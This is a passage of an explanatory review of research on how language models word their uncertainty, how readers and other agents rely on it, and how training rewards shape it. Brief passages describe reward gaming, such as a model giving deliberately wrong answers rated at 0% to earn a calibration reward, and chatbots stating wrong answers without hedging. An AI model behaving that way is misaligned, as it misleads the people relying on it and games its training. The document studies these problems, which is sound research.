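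Participants without AI did best, but the fictional system was wrong half the time, so this result is weak evidence about AI search in general. Access to the system's unhedged answers raised accuracy from 77.9% to 88.5% when they were right and lowered it from 64.7% to 33.0% when they were wrong. At these rates, such a system would improve overall accuracy only if it were right more than about 75% of the time, although people might treat a more accurate system differently.

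### Lower trust and better-placed trust

Hedges can reduce agreement with an AI by making people doubt everything it writes. Researchers therefore have to look at the AI's right and wrong answers separately to find out whether people's trust became better placed. Kim and colleagues did this in an exploratory analysis that they had not planned before the experiment. The table shows how often participants answered correctly.

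| Hedge | AI's answer | Accuracy without the hedge | Accuracy with the hedge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | right | 92.2% | 89.2% | −3.0 points |
| First-person | wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% | +8.4 points |
| Impersonal | right | 94.8% | 83.1% | −11.7 points |
| Impersonal | wrong | 32.8% | 48.0% | +15.2 points |

Both kinds of hedge made people reject more wrong answers than right ones. But impersonal hedges also made them reject many more right answers, so lower trust accounted for much of that effect.

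The hedges probably helped by prompting people to check the answers. They couldn't have shown people which answers were wrong, because Kim and colleagues had placed them at random. People in the group with first-person hedges reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Several participants also wrote that the system's uncertainty had prompted them to search or follow the links.

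In Steyvers and colleagues' study, wording that matched the model's confidence helped participants judge which answers to doubt, but they had no way to find better ones. A hedge is most useful when it marks the answers most likely to be wrong and the reader can check them.

Uncertainty cues can also discourage people from checking an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment that varied which part of an answer carried the uncertainty information. Marking individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often. Marking the relations an answer asserts between things didn't change agreement, but people clicked fewer links, searched the web less and said they relied more on the AI, including its uncertainty information. They may have felt that the AI had already done the checking for them.

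These cues differ from a written "I'm not sure", so the result doesn't directly contradict Kim and colleagues, but it suggests that a design that makes people more careful in one form may make them less careful in another. In *CURE2026*, a workshop on the subject, Gajcin, Jeromela and colleagues (2026) write that there is still no consensus on guidelines for communicating uncertainty to users.

### Confident words and plain answers

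Small changes in wording can have large effects on reliance. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an AI's answer to a trivia question 4% of the time after seeing "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 88% after "I'm sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". All the percentages the paper lists are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so differences of a few points mean little. The phrases didn't come from a model answering these questions.

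In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) report that people tend to rely even more on plain answers, such as "The answer is…", than on confidently worded ones. A model can therefore mislead people about its confidence without claiming to be sure. In a March 2025 test described by Ulmer and colleagues, the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged only 7.5% of its responses, and it never declined to answer.

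However, Rathi and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu, Song and Lee in which a medium level of expressed uncertainty increased trust.

### Readers of other languages

Rathi and colleagues also tested whether the same person relies on uncertainty words differently in different languages. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, along with only the opening words of the AI's response, such as "I think it's…". For each question, participants chose whether to rely on the response or look up the answer.

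To measure the danger of confident wording, Rathi and colleagues multiply two rates:

overreliance risk = share of confident answers people rely on × share of confident answers that are wrong

The second rate comes from GPT-4o's answers to multiple-choice questions, after they had instructed it to include a phrase expressing its confidence.

| Language | Reliance on confident wording | Confident answers that were wrong | Overreliance risk |
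|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o followed each language's habits for expressing uncertainty to some extent. In Japanese, 59% of its uncertainty phrases were weak ones such as "I think". People still relied more on answers in Japanese than in English at every level of confidence, even when the phrases were weak. Readers seem to discount hedges in languages where they are common.

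Rathi and colleagues conclude that the extra hedging doesn't protect Japanese readers. The risk in the table doesn't fully establish this, because it covers only answers that sound confident. The risk over all answers also depends on how often GPT-4o sounds confident in each language and how many of its hedged answers are wrong. The participants also judged each phrase without seeing an answer. Still, a developer who tests hedges only on English speakers could badly misjudge their effect on speakers of other languages.

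### Whether readers learn a model's habits

People learn to adjust for a colleague who always exaggerates, and they might similarly learn what a particular model means by "likely". Ulmer and colleagues review experiments in which confident speakers seemed persuasive at first but lost credibility once listeners found out they were wrong. Speakers who hedged kept people's trust better.

But people can learn this way only if they find out who was right. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes earlier evidence that people who look things up with language models notice whether responses are consistent more than whether they are correct. A model that repeats the same mistake may therefore keep their trust.

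Even a reader who always found out whether the model was right would need many cases to learn how often "likely" answers are correct. If a model is right 70% of the time when it writes "likely", the share of correct answers in a sample of 20 could easily be anywhere from 50% to 90%. That range is too wide for the reader to judge whether "likely" is above or below a treatment threshold of 75%.

A reader would also have to relearn what a model means by an uncertainty word for each subject. Liu and Cohan found that the confidence behind a model's expressions often changes considerably between datasets, so what a doctor learns from questions about drug doses might mislead her about rare diseases. Neither Steyvers and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues followed people over weeks of use, and the latter acknowledge that repeated use might change the results. People may still learn to trust or distrust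 a model in general, but they are much less likely to learn how much confidence each word conveys.

### Whether context corrects a vague word

A doctor who misinterprets a model's statement that a disease is "unlikely" could correct herself using what she knows about the patient's symptoms, as long as that knowledge didn't come from the model. Ulmer and colleagues point out that people judge a claim partly by how reliable the source seems and partly by how plausible the content is. But people often ask a model about things they don't know, which makes plausibility hard to judge.

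In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, the main context people had for judging an answer was the explanation, which helped very little, whatever its length. People who thought they knew a subject well were about as good at judging GPT-3.5's answers as people who didn't (the AUROCs were 0.60 and 0.58, a difference that could be due to chance). Most participants had no specialist training, so a doctor might still do better in her own field.

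Sources are a more promising kind of context, but only if people read them. One of Kim and colleagues' participants assumed the AI was right whenever a link's title matched the AI's answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* describes earlier experiments in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, and others in which citations increased trust even when they supported the claim poorly.

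### Whether too much hedging makes people ignore good answers

A model that hedges everything may lead people to reject answers that are right. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, this happened with individual hedged answers, though the groups that saw hedges weren't less accurate overall on the questions that the system answered correctly. One can use their estimates to work out when a hedge does more good than harm. If *r* is the probability that the answer is right, adding a hedge changes people's accuracy by

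(1 − *r*) × gain on wrong answers − *r* × loss on right answers

For first-person hedges, the gain is 8.4 points and the loss is 3.0, so the hedge helps if the answer has less than about a 74% chance of being right. For impersonal hedges, the gain is 15.2 points and the loss is 11.7, so the limit is about 57%. The estimates are too uncertain for these limits to be used as rules, but they show why a model shouldn't hedge answers that are almost certainly right.

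Models' confidence doesn't cleanly separate their right answers from their wrong ones. Yona and colleagues put its AUROC at 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. They estimate that a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate to 5%.

If the model hedges those answers instead of withholding them, readers can still see them. Suppose 75 of a model's 100 answers are right, and it hedges just enough answers to bring the error rate among the rest down to 5%. If it hedges half of the right answers, it hedges about 60 answers, and about 62% of those are right. By Kim and colleagues' estimates, first-person hedges would then raise people's accuracy on the hedged answers by about one percentage point, and impersonal hedges would lower it by about one and a half. Both effects are close to zero because so many of the hedged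 answers are right.

Frequent hedges could also fail in the opposite way, if readers stop taking them seriously. When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the system expressed uncertainty, most of those who had seen hedges thought it had been unable to answer the question. A few thought the hedges were meant to avoid liability, or that the system wasn't allowed to give medical advice. A reader who sees a hedge as a disclaimer has little reason to check the answer, and will probably ignore the hedge when the model really is unsure.

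## How AI agents pass confidence to one another

When one AI agent passes work to another, it often sends only a search query, a name or a figure. The receiving agent may therefore get no sign of doubt, whereas a person reading a model's answer can at least see its wording.

### What a handoff leaves out

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when one agent hands off to another, the receiver gets the sender's decision without the sender's doubt about it. In the paper's example, an agent has to choose one of three search queries.

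| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident agent | 95% | 3% | 2% | Query 1 |
| Unsure agent | 36% | 34% | 30% | Query 1 |

The next agent or tool gets the same text in both cases, so it can't tell from the query alone which case it is in. It may notice later that the search results look weak, but it won't learn that two other queries were almost as good.

An agent may trust another agent's shaky decision because it arrives in a tidy, usable form, which Shi and colleagues call *confidence laundering*. Suppose someone asks where the composer of *The Dark Knight* soundtrack was born. The film had two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. An agent that hesitated between them may pass on only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany, so the next agent has no reason to ask which composer the question meant.

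As a remedy, Shi and colleagues propose sending the receiver some of the sender's *hidden states*, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. They tested this with Qwen-1.5B, a small model that answered HotpotQA questions using web search. They sampled 20 answers to each question and labelled the question uncertain if the answers differed widely in meaning. A second program then tried to predict the label from what the model sent.

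| What the model handed over | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.62 | 70% |
| Answer and an uncertainty score | 0.67 | 77% |
| Answer and a description of the uncertainty | 0.79 | 79% |
| Answer and hidden states | 0.87 | 89% |

The accuracies look better than they are. In a related analysis of 600 questions, about 79% counted as uncertain. If the test used the same cut-off, a program that always guessed "uncertain" would have been as accurate as the written descriptions and more accurate than the scores.

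The test also doesn't show that a number is a poor way to pass on doubt. The labels were based on the spread of the 20 answers, so a model that passed on that spread as a number would have let the program guess almost every label. The score used in the test was evidently less informative. The program didn't have to act on what it received, so the results don't show whether hidden states would lead an agent to better decisions. Hidden states are also harder to use than text, since the system's builders need access to the internals of both models and the receiver has to be able to interpret the sender's hidden states.

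### Three likely steps

Doubt can also disappear when every agent reports it honestly. Suppose a doctor uses a system of three agents to find out whether a drug explains her patient's dizziness. One agent finds the best trial of the drug, the next extracts the rate of dizziness from it, and the last uses that rate to judge the patient's case. Each agent is right 80% of the time if its input is correct, independently of the others, and a mistake at any step ruins the conclusion. The chance that the conclusion is sound is

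0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%

Each agent can truthfully call its own step "likely", but the doctor sees only the last message, in which the final agent calls the drug the likely cause. If she takes "likely" to mean 80%, her estimate is 29 points too high. She acts at 75% or above, so she would act on a conclusion that has only a 51% chance of being right.

The 51% figure assumes that the steps fail independently. Suppose each agent handles its step correctly in 80% of all runs. If all three fail on the same difficult cases, the whole chain is right 80% of the time, but if no two ever fail in the same run, it is right only 40% of the time. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that well-calibrated steps don't guarantee a well-calibrated chain. They examined runs of up to 50 steps with four models and found that errors at different steps were related,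 so one can't just multiply the steps' probabilities. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the late stages.

A later agent may also repair an earlier mistake. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish receivers that pass on an error, receivers that correct it and receivers that replace a right answer with a wrong one. If *a* is the chance that the input is right, *r* the receiver's accuracy on right inputs and *c* its accuracy on wrong ones, then

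final accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *c*

In the doctor's system, the last agent gets a correct input 64% of the time. If it could reach the right conclusion from a quarter of the wrong inputs, it would be right 60% of the time instead of 51%. To do that without rechecking everything, it needs some indication of which reports to doubt.

Ganguly and colleagues estimate the risk of error from finished runs. Their method uses the text of each exchange to learn two effects on the receiver's risk, one for when the sender was right and one for when it was wrong, and weights them by the sender's own estimated risk. An earlier method, PropUQ-MAS, relied on the assumption that a higher risk for the sender never lowers the receiver's risk, which rules out some ways a receiver can correct a mistake. Across three ways of connecting four agents, the new method's AUROC for the final answer averaged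 about 0.05 higher than an established baseline's. Because the method needs the receiver's reply, it can flag an answer for review but can't help the receiver decide what to check.

### Agreement between agents

Some systems send the same question to several agents and treat agreement as a sign that the answer is right. Suppose three agents each answer yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy. If their errors are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time and all three are wrong 0.8% of the time. A unanimous answer is therefore right about 98% of the time (51.2 / 52.0).

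Now suppose that on 10% of questions, all three agents rely on the same misleading article and are all wrong. On the rest, their errors are independent, and each agent is still right on 80% of questions overall. All three are then right on 63% of questions and wrong on 10%, so a unanimous answer is right only 86% of the time and is about nine times as likely to be wrong as before.

Real agents do share errors. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, combined four open models with five styles of prompt to make 20 agents and gave them questions from five benchmarks. The agents either answered alone or communicated in one of four patterns:

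- In a debate, each agent saw all the others' answers and could revise its own.
- In a chain, each agent saw the answers of those before it.
- With a hub, one agent saw everyone's answers, and the rest answered alone.
- In a tree, agents answered in layers, and each agent above the bottom layer saw two answers from the layer below.

They then measured how strongly pairs of agents tended to be right or wrong on the same questions. The correlation was about 0.35 for two agents that answered alone, with different models and prompts. A chain added 0.18 to this, a debate 0.12, a tree 0.07 and a hub 0.01. Using the same model added 0.10, and using the same style of prompt added less than 0.01, which suggests that giving one model several roles doesn't make its errors much more independent. The estimate for a shared model may be unreliable, because the same analysis attributes 0.00% of the variation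 between pairs to sharing a model, which is hard to reconcile with an effect of that size.

### What happens in a debate

A higher correlation isn't necessarily harmful, since agents that persuade each other of the right answer also become more alike. Huang and colleagues therefore compared each agent's answer with the one it gave when working alone. The table shows how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

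| Benchmark | Right to wrong: debate | chain | hub | Wrong to right: debate | chain | hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 25.6% | 31.7% | 23.1% | 11.1% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (expert knowledge) | 19.2% | 21.5% | 17.1% | 20.2% | 21.8% | 12.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 15.0% | 15.7% | 13.3% | 28.7% | 28.9% | 19.8% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 5.4% | 7.1% | 6.3% | 39.6% | 35.1% | 15.9% |
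| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.9% | 6.1% | 6.0% | 54.7% | 54.5% | 24.9% |

Huang and colleagues attribute these changes to communication, but the hub columns suggest that much of the change has another cause. With a hub, all agents but one answer without seeing anyone else's work, yet 23.1% of the right answers to TruthfulQA still became wrong. Most of that must be ordinary variation between runs of a model. The share of right answers that became wrong was only about 2.5 percentage points higher with debate than with the hub, and about 8.6 points higher with the chain.

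Debate improved average accuracy on all five benchmarks, by 3 to 7 points. On TruthfulQA, right answers were more likely to change than wrong ones, but accuracy still rose because the agents started with many more wrong answers than right ones.

A group's confidence is often measured by the share of agents that vote for the winning answer. The average calibration error of this measure was 14.6 points after a debate, 18.0 when the agents voted without communicating and 19.5 in a chain, so communication doesn't always make a group's confidence less reliable. Without communication, a group can look too unsure, because agents that are wrong often choose different wrong answers and the right answer wins with a small share of the vote. In a chain, agents can settle on the same wrong answer, and on TruthfulQA the vote made the group look much too sure.

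*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) models how false claims spread when agents treat repetition by others as evidence. Six agents discussed questions from TruthfulQA and TriviaQA over five rounds. A defence that checked claims against outside sources, lowered trust in unreliable agents and isolated some of them reduced the share of false claims from 11.8% to 7.2%. Because the defence included fact-checking, the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from limiting the agents' influence on each other.

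### How models judge hedged answers

Agents also respond to how an answer is worded. Many systems use a model as a judge to grade answers or pick the best of several. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested such judges on answers with and without expressions of certainty or doubt, shown individually or in pairs. The wording affected the verdicts of all the judges, including GPT-4o. They tended to mark answers down for both kinds of expression, but more so for doubt.

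When AI agents hand off work, a judge often decides which answer goes to the next agent. If one agent writes "it is probably Princeton" and another writes "Oxford", the judge may prefer Oxford just because it has no hedge. An honest hedge then makes an answer less likely to be passed on.

### A probability in every report

A judge can't penalise a hedge if the agent passes on its confidence separately from its answer. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents MASCAL, a method that trains agents to attach a probability to each report and to use the probabilities they receive.

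The sending agent first does its part of the task and gives an answer. It then writes a short analysis of what could be wrong with the answer and ends with one of two special tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. The system doesn't use the token itself but the scores *z* that the model gives to the two tokens:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(*z* high − *z* low))

If the score for "high" is 1.39 above the score for "low", the confidence is 80%. The report to the next agent contains the question, the answer, the supporting evidence and this probability.

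During training, the model attempts each question eight times and learns to favour the attempts that earn more than the average reward. One reward, given for a right answer, affects only the reasoning and the answer. A second, which grows as the stated probability gets closer to the outcome, affects only the analysis. Without this separation, the model could learn to earn a perfect confidence reward by giving obviously wrong answers and rating them at 0%. A further training signal adjusts the probability directly.

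Fan and colleagues train the sender first, then freeze it and have it write reports on new questions. The receiver trains on these reports, mistakes included, so it sees the kind of probabilities it will get in use. It also learns more from the parts of its work that depend on the sender's probability. To find these, the researchers hide the probability and check how much this changes the chance *P* of each token *t* that the receiver wrote:

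change = |log *P*(*t* with the probability) − log *P*(*t* without it)|

weight = 1 + 0.5 × (tanh(change) − average of tanh(change) over all the tokens)

Suppose the receiver starts a new search, and the chance of its doing so was 60% when it saw the sender's probability and 20% when it didn't. The change in log probability is log 3, and its tanh is 0.8. If the average is 0.1, the token that starts the search gets a weight of 1.35, so it counts 35% more than usual when training rewards or discourages the attempt. A token that would have been just as likely without the sender's probability gets a weight of 0.95.

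### What MASCAL achieved

All the agents started from the same model, Qwen3-8B. In the *handoff* tests, the sender answered one part of a question with a single search, and the receiver had up to two more searches to answer the whole question. In *fusion*, the receiver got two reports on the same part. In *review*, the sender solved the whole problem and the receiver checked the solution. The table shows the share of final answers that were correct. For the last two columns, Fan and colleagues took the finished system and either marked the sender's probability as unavailable or replaced it with a random number.

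| Task | One agent | Several agents, no probability | MASCAL | Probability hidden | Probability random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff | 50.5% | 47.5% | 59.0% | 50.0% | 49.3% |
| Fusion | 50.5% | 54.8% | 61.5% | 55.0% | 54.8% |
| Review, logic | 71.5% | 73.9% | 76.6% | 76.3% | 73.9% |
| Review, mathematics | 72.8% | 72.9% | 78.7% | 77.4% | 73.1% |

In the handoff tests, two agents that passed no probability between them did worse than one agent alone, while MASCAL did 8.5 points better. When the sender's confidence was low, receivers searched more often and reviewers changed more answers.

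Hiding the probability lowered the score by 9 points in the handoff tests, but this probably overstates the value of the information. In training, the receiver always had a probability when it worked on a question, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar situation. The review tests are more informative. In mathematics, hiding the probability lowered the score by only 1.3 points, because the reviewer could still inspect the solution, while random probabilities lowered it by 5.6 points. The meaningless numbers influenced the reviewer's decisions even though it could check the work itself.

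MASCAL's confidence in its final answers was also more accurate. In the handoff tests its Brier score was 0.195, compared with 0.450 for the agents that passed on no probability. A system that gave every answer 50% confidence would score 0.25. AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.82.

Poorly calibrated probabilities can be worse than none. When Fan and colleagues left out the training signal that directly adjusts the receiver's stated probability, accuracy in fusion fell to 51.8%, below the 54.8% that agents achieved without exchanging probabilities.

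Two methods from research on debate did less well. ConfMAD, published in 2025, calculates an agent's confidence from its token probabilities and then corrects it. DMAD, published in 2026, trains agents to state their confidence and use the confidence other agents state. In the handoff tests, DMAD reached 49.8% and ConfMAD 46.8%, close to the 47.5% that agents reached without exchanging probabilities. In the other three tests, both did worse than agents that exchanged none, and in mathematics they reached only 65.3% and 52.4%. These results don't show how well the methods work in debates, because Fan and colleagues tested them on tasks where one agent builds on another's work.

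Fan and colleagues also tested the trained agents, without further training, in chains with two and three handoffs. Accuracy was 37.9% and 20.2%, compared with 32.4% and 17.2% for agents without a probability. The researchers emphasise that MASCAL's Brier score stayed low, at 0.190 and 0.174, but a low score is easier to get when most answers are wrong. With three handoffs, giving every answer a probability of 20.2% would score 0.161, which is better than MASCAL's 0.174. MASCAL's probabilities still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well on these chains, with an AUROC of 0.76.

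### Comparing agents with themselves

MASCAL helps an agent decide what to do with a report. Huang and colleagues' method, CAGE-CAL, instead estimates how much to trust a group's answer after the agents have voted.

The method runs the same agents twice on each question, once communicating and once alone. For each run, it builds a network that records which agents saw each other's answers, which gave the same answer, which share a model or a style of prompt, and which tended to be right or wrong together on similar past questions. A trained program turns each network into a list of numbers, then uses the two lists and the difference between them to estimate the probability that the group is right. If the agents agree only after talking to each other, the program can learn to give their agreement less weight.

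The raw share of votes had an average calibration error of 18.0 points and an AUROC of 0.73. A simple correction based on how often groups with a similar share had been right reduced the error to 7.0 points, and CAGE-CAL reduced it to 5.6. CAGE-CAL's advantage in ranking was larger, with an AUROC of 0.84. It also did nearly as well on a pattern of communication absent from its training data.

Comparing the communicating agents with agents voting alone added little. A version that used only the network of communicating agents had an AUROC of 0.813. Adding the network of agents voting alone raised it to 0.819, a smaller difference than the variation between runs. Most of the benefit seems to come from knowing how the agents are connected and which of them tend to fail together, so a developer may not need to run every agent twice.

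### Words or numbers

Agents can use numbers instead of words to tell each other how sure they are. A number avoids the errors that arise when two models read "possible" differently or when an agent drops a hedge while rewriting a message. The receiver can also compare the number with a threshold or combine it with its own confidence. Fan and colleagues compared MASCAL's probability, which comes from token scores, with a percentage that the agent writes in its text. They didn't test words such as "likely". Accuracy in the handoff tests was 59.0% with MASCAL's probability and 50.0% with the written percentage. In logic, the sender's written percentages were no better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Developers who can't see a model's token probabilities may still have to use written percentages.

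A single number also doesn't show why the sender is unsure. In the film composer example, "60%" would make the next agent more careful, but the agent would know what to check if it were told "the film had two composers". Shi and colleagues point out that an ambiguous question calls for clarification, while a weak source calls for another search. The sender may well give the same percentage in both cases.

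Numbers can also be ambiguous about what they cover. In the doctor's system, the second agent might report 80% for its own step or 64% for everything so far. If the last agent takes the 80% to cover both steps, it arrives at 64% for the conclusion. If it receives the 64% and multiplies it by the first agent's 80% again, it arrives at 41%. The last agent needs to be told what the number covers to arrive at the correct 51%. If three agents each report 80%, the numbers also don't show whether they all read the same article.

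Finally, how much a receiver should rely on a confidence number depends on which sender it came from. MASCAL's receivers learned this from reports by the sender they would work with, and every agent came from the same base model. If a developer replaces the sender with another company's model, the new model's "80%" claims may be right at a different rate, much as one model's "likely" can differ from another's.

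For most handoffs, then, an agent should give a probability, note which steps it covers, and briefly state the main reason for doubt and the source behind the answer. In the doctor's system, the last agent could then tell her that the drug has about a 51% chance of being the cause and that the weakest point is the choice of trial, and by her own rule she would order another test.

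## Training models to word their uncertainty

Whether a model writes "likely", "80%" or a plain answer depends largely on what its training rewarded. Developers first train a language model to predict text, after which its token probabilities are often fairly well calibrated. They then train it to give answers that score well. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which this later training made models overconfident, even if they had been well calibrated before.

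### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and zero for any other response. A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that admitting ignorance is never the best choice under such grading, whatever the model's confidence. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give some, but under its scoring guide a fair answer with made-up details may still score higher than "I don't know".

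The effect appears on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that o4-mini still has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

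Right-or-wrong grading explains why models guess, but not why they leave out hedges. If the grader checks only the name, a model that writes "probably Princeton" gets the same score as one that writes "Princeton".

Tests can discourage guessing by taking away points for errors. If a wrong answer costs *L* points and "I don't know" scores zero, an answer with probability *p* of being right is worth

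*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

on average, which is positive when *p* is above *L* / (1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3, it pays to answer only above 75%. (The 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but 2 would put it at 67%. The 2026 version has the right figure.)

Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the scoring in the question, so that a model can guess when errors are free and hold back when they are expensive. They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple precaution, in which the model answers twice and withholds its answer if it judges the two inconsistent. When the questions didn't mention the scoring, the precaution reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would have had a reason to leave it out. When the questions stated the scoring, the precaution improved every model's score at every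 penalty from 0 to 9. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of withholding one.)

However, stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the precaution, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right. Kalai and colleagues didn't train any model on the new scoring, so the experiment shows what such tests would reward but not how models would change in response.

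### What raters and reward models prefer

Hedges do worse in training based on people's preferences. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which they prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

*Relying on the Unreliable* examined both the human ratings and a reward model. The reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for statements with expressions of certainty. The raters chose plain text 9% more often than text with expressions of certainty. Both the raters and the reward model penalized hedges. Models trained with RLHF used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while models without it did the opposite. The penalty on hedges could produce this shift by itself, even though neither the raters nor the reward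 model favored expressions of certainty.

Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that all the models tested preferred wrong answers stated directly to wrong answers with a hedge. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer contained a hedge. After the researchers adjusted the models to counter the bias, the models preferred direct wording for questions where they had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, and hedged wording where they had ranked them wrongly. This is closer to what developers want, but it depends on the reward model's uncertainty, and the chatbot may be unsure of different questions.

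### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues change the reward itself. Their method, *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), has the model write an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is one point for a right answer minus the squared error that the Brier score uses:

reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

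If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²] = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the model's average reward is 0.49 if it states 70%, 0.43 if it states 95% and 0.40 if it states 40%. Right-or-wrong grading would give an average reward of 0.70 in all three cases.

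The remaining *p*² rises with the chance of being right, so the model also does best by choosing its most probable answer. MASCAL needs separate rewards to stop a model from deliberately giving wrong answers and rating them at 0%. In RLCR, such an answer earns zero, and any answer with some chance of being right earns more than zero on average if the model states that chance.

Damani and colleagues require a scoring rule with a bounded penalty. The logarithmic penalty that VOCAL uses to fit its values would still make *q* = *p* the best confidence to state if it replaced the squared error. But it would penalize doubtful answers so heavily that a model whose best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right would score higher by answering wrongly on purpose.

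### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs of text, which included both, one or neither of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

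| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 53 points | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40 points | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46 points | 0.50 |
| The same, with a second model that rates the answers | 63.0% | 7 points | 0.66 | 53.9% | 24 points | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21 points | 0.68 |

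The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward seems to have stated nearly 100% confidence every time, since its accuracy and calibration error add up to 100 in both settings. RLCR almost eliminated the error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets it halved the error to 21 points, which is still a lot. A doctor who treats only when the probability is at least 75% could not rely on a stated 80% that might be off by that much.

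RLCR also has the model write a short analysis of its uncertainty before it states a number, but the reward matters more than the analysis. On HotpotQA, RLCR's calibration error was 9 points without the analysis. Adding an analysis to the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward only reduced its error from 37 points to 34.

In another test, the researchers had the model answer the same question several times and added up its confidence in the different answers. At most one can be right, so the total should not exceed 100%. The total stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded it on other datasets, where the model could be quite confident in two contradictory answers.

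### Choosing a word for readers who differ

RLCR trains a model to state numbers, which can sound odd in conversation. Kalai and colleagues give the example "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." But if the model uses a word, readers will disagree about what it means, and this adds to their error. Suppose the true probability is *p* and readers take a word to mean various probabilities *r*, with mean *m*. Then

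average of (*r* − *p*)² = (*m* − *p*)² + variance of the readings

This holds because each reader's error is the difference between her reading and the mean, plus the difference between the mean and *p*. When the sum is squared, the cross term averages to zero because readings above the mean cancel those below it.

A word can therefore convey roughly the right probability on average and still mislead individual readers. Suppose a model is choosing a phrase for a 40% chance. On average, people take "possible" to mean about 37% and "about even" to mean about 50%. The standard deviations in the table are assumed for this example.

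| Phrase | Mean reading | Spread | Error of the mean, squared | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 37% | 25 points | 0.001 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| About even | 50% | 5 points | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.013 |

"About even" is ten points off on average and "possible" only three, but the expected squared error of "possible" is five times as large. On these figures, "about even" has the smaller expected squared error for every probability above about 20%, though at 25% "unlikely" would probably do better than either.

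The phrase with the smaller squared error usually leads to better decisions, but not always. Suppose doctors test for a disease if its probability is above 25%, and their interpretations of each phrase follow a bell curve. If the model writes "about even" for a 40% chance, practically all of them correctly order the test. If it writes "possible", almost a third interpret the word as less than 25% and skip the test. But if their threshold were 45%, no test would be needed, and 84% would order one after reading "about even", compared with 37% after reading "possible". If the model has information about the decision, it can choose its wording accordingly. Otherwise, squared error is a reasonable general guide.

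### Training for the listener

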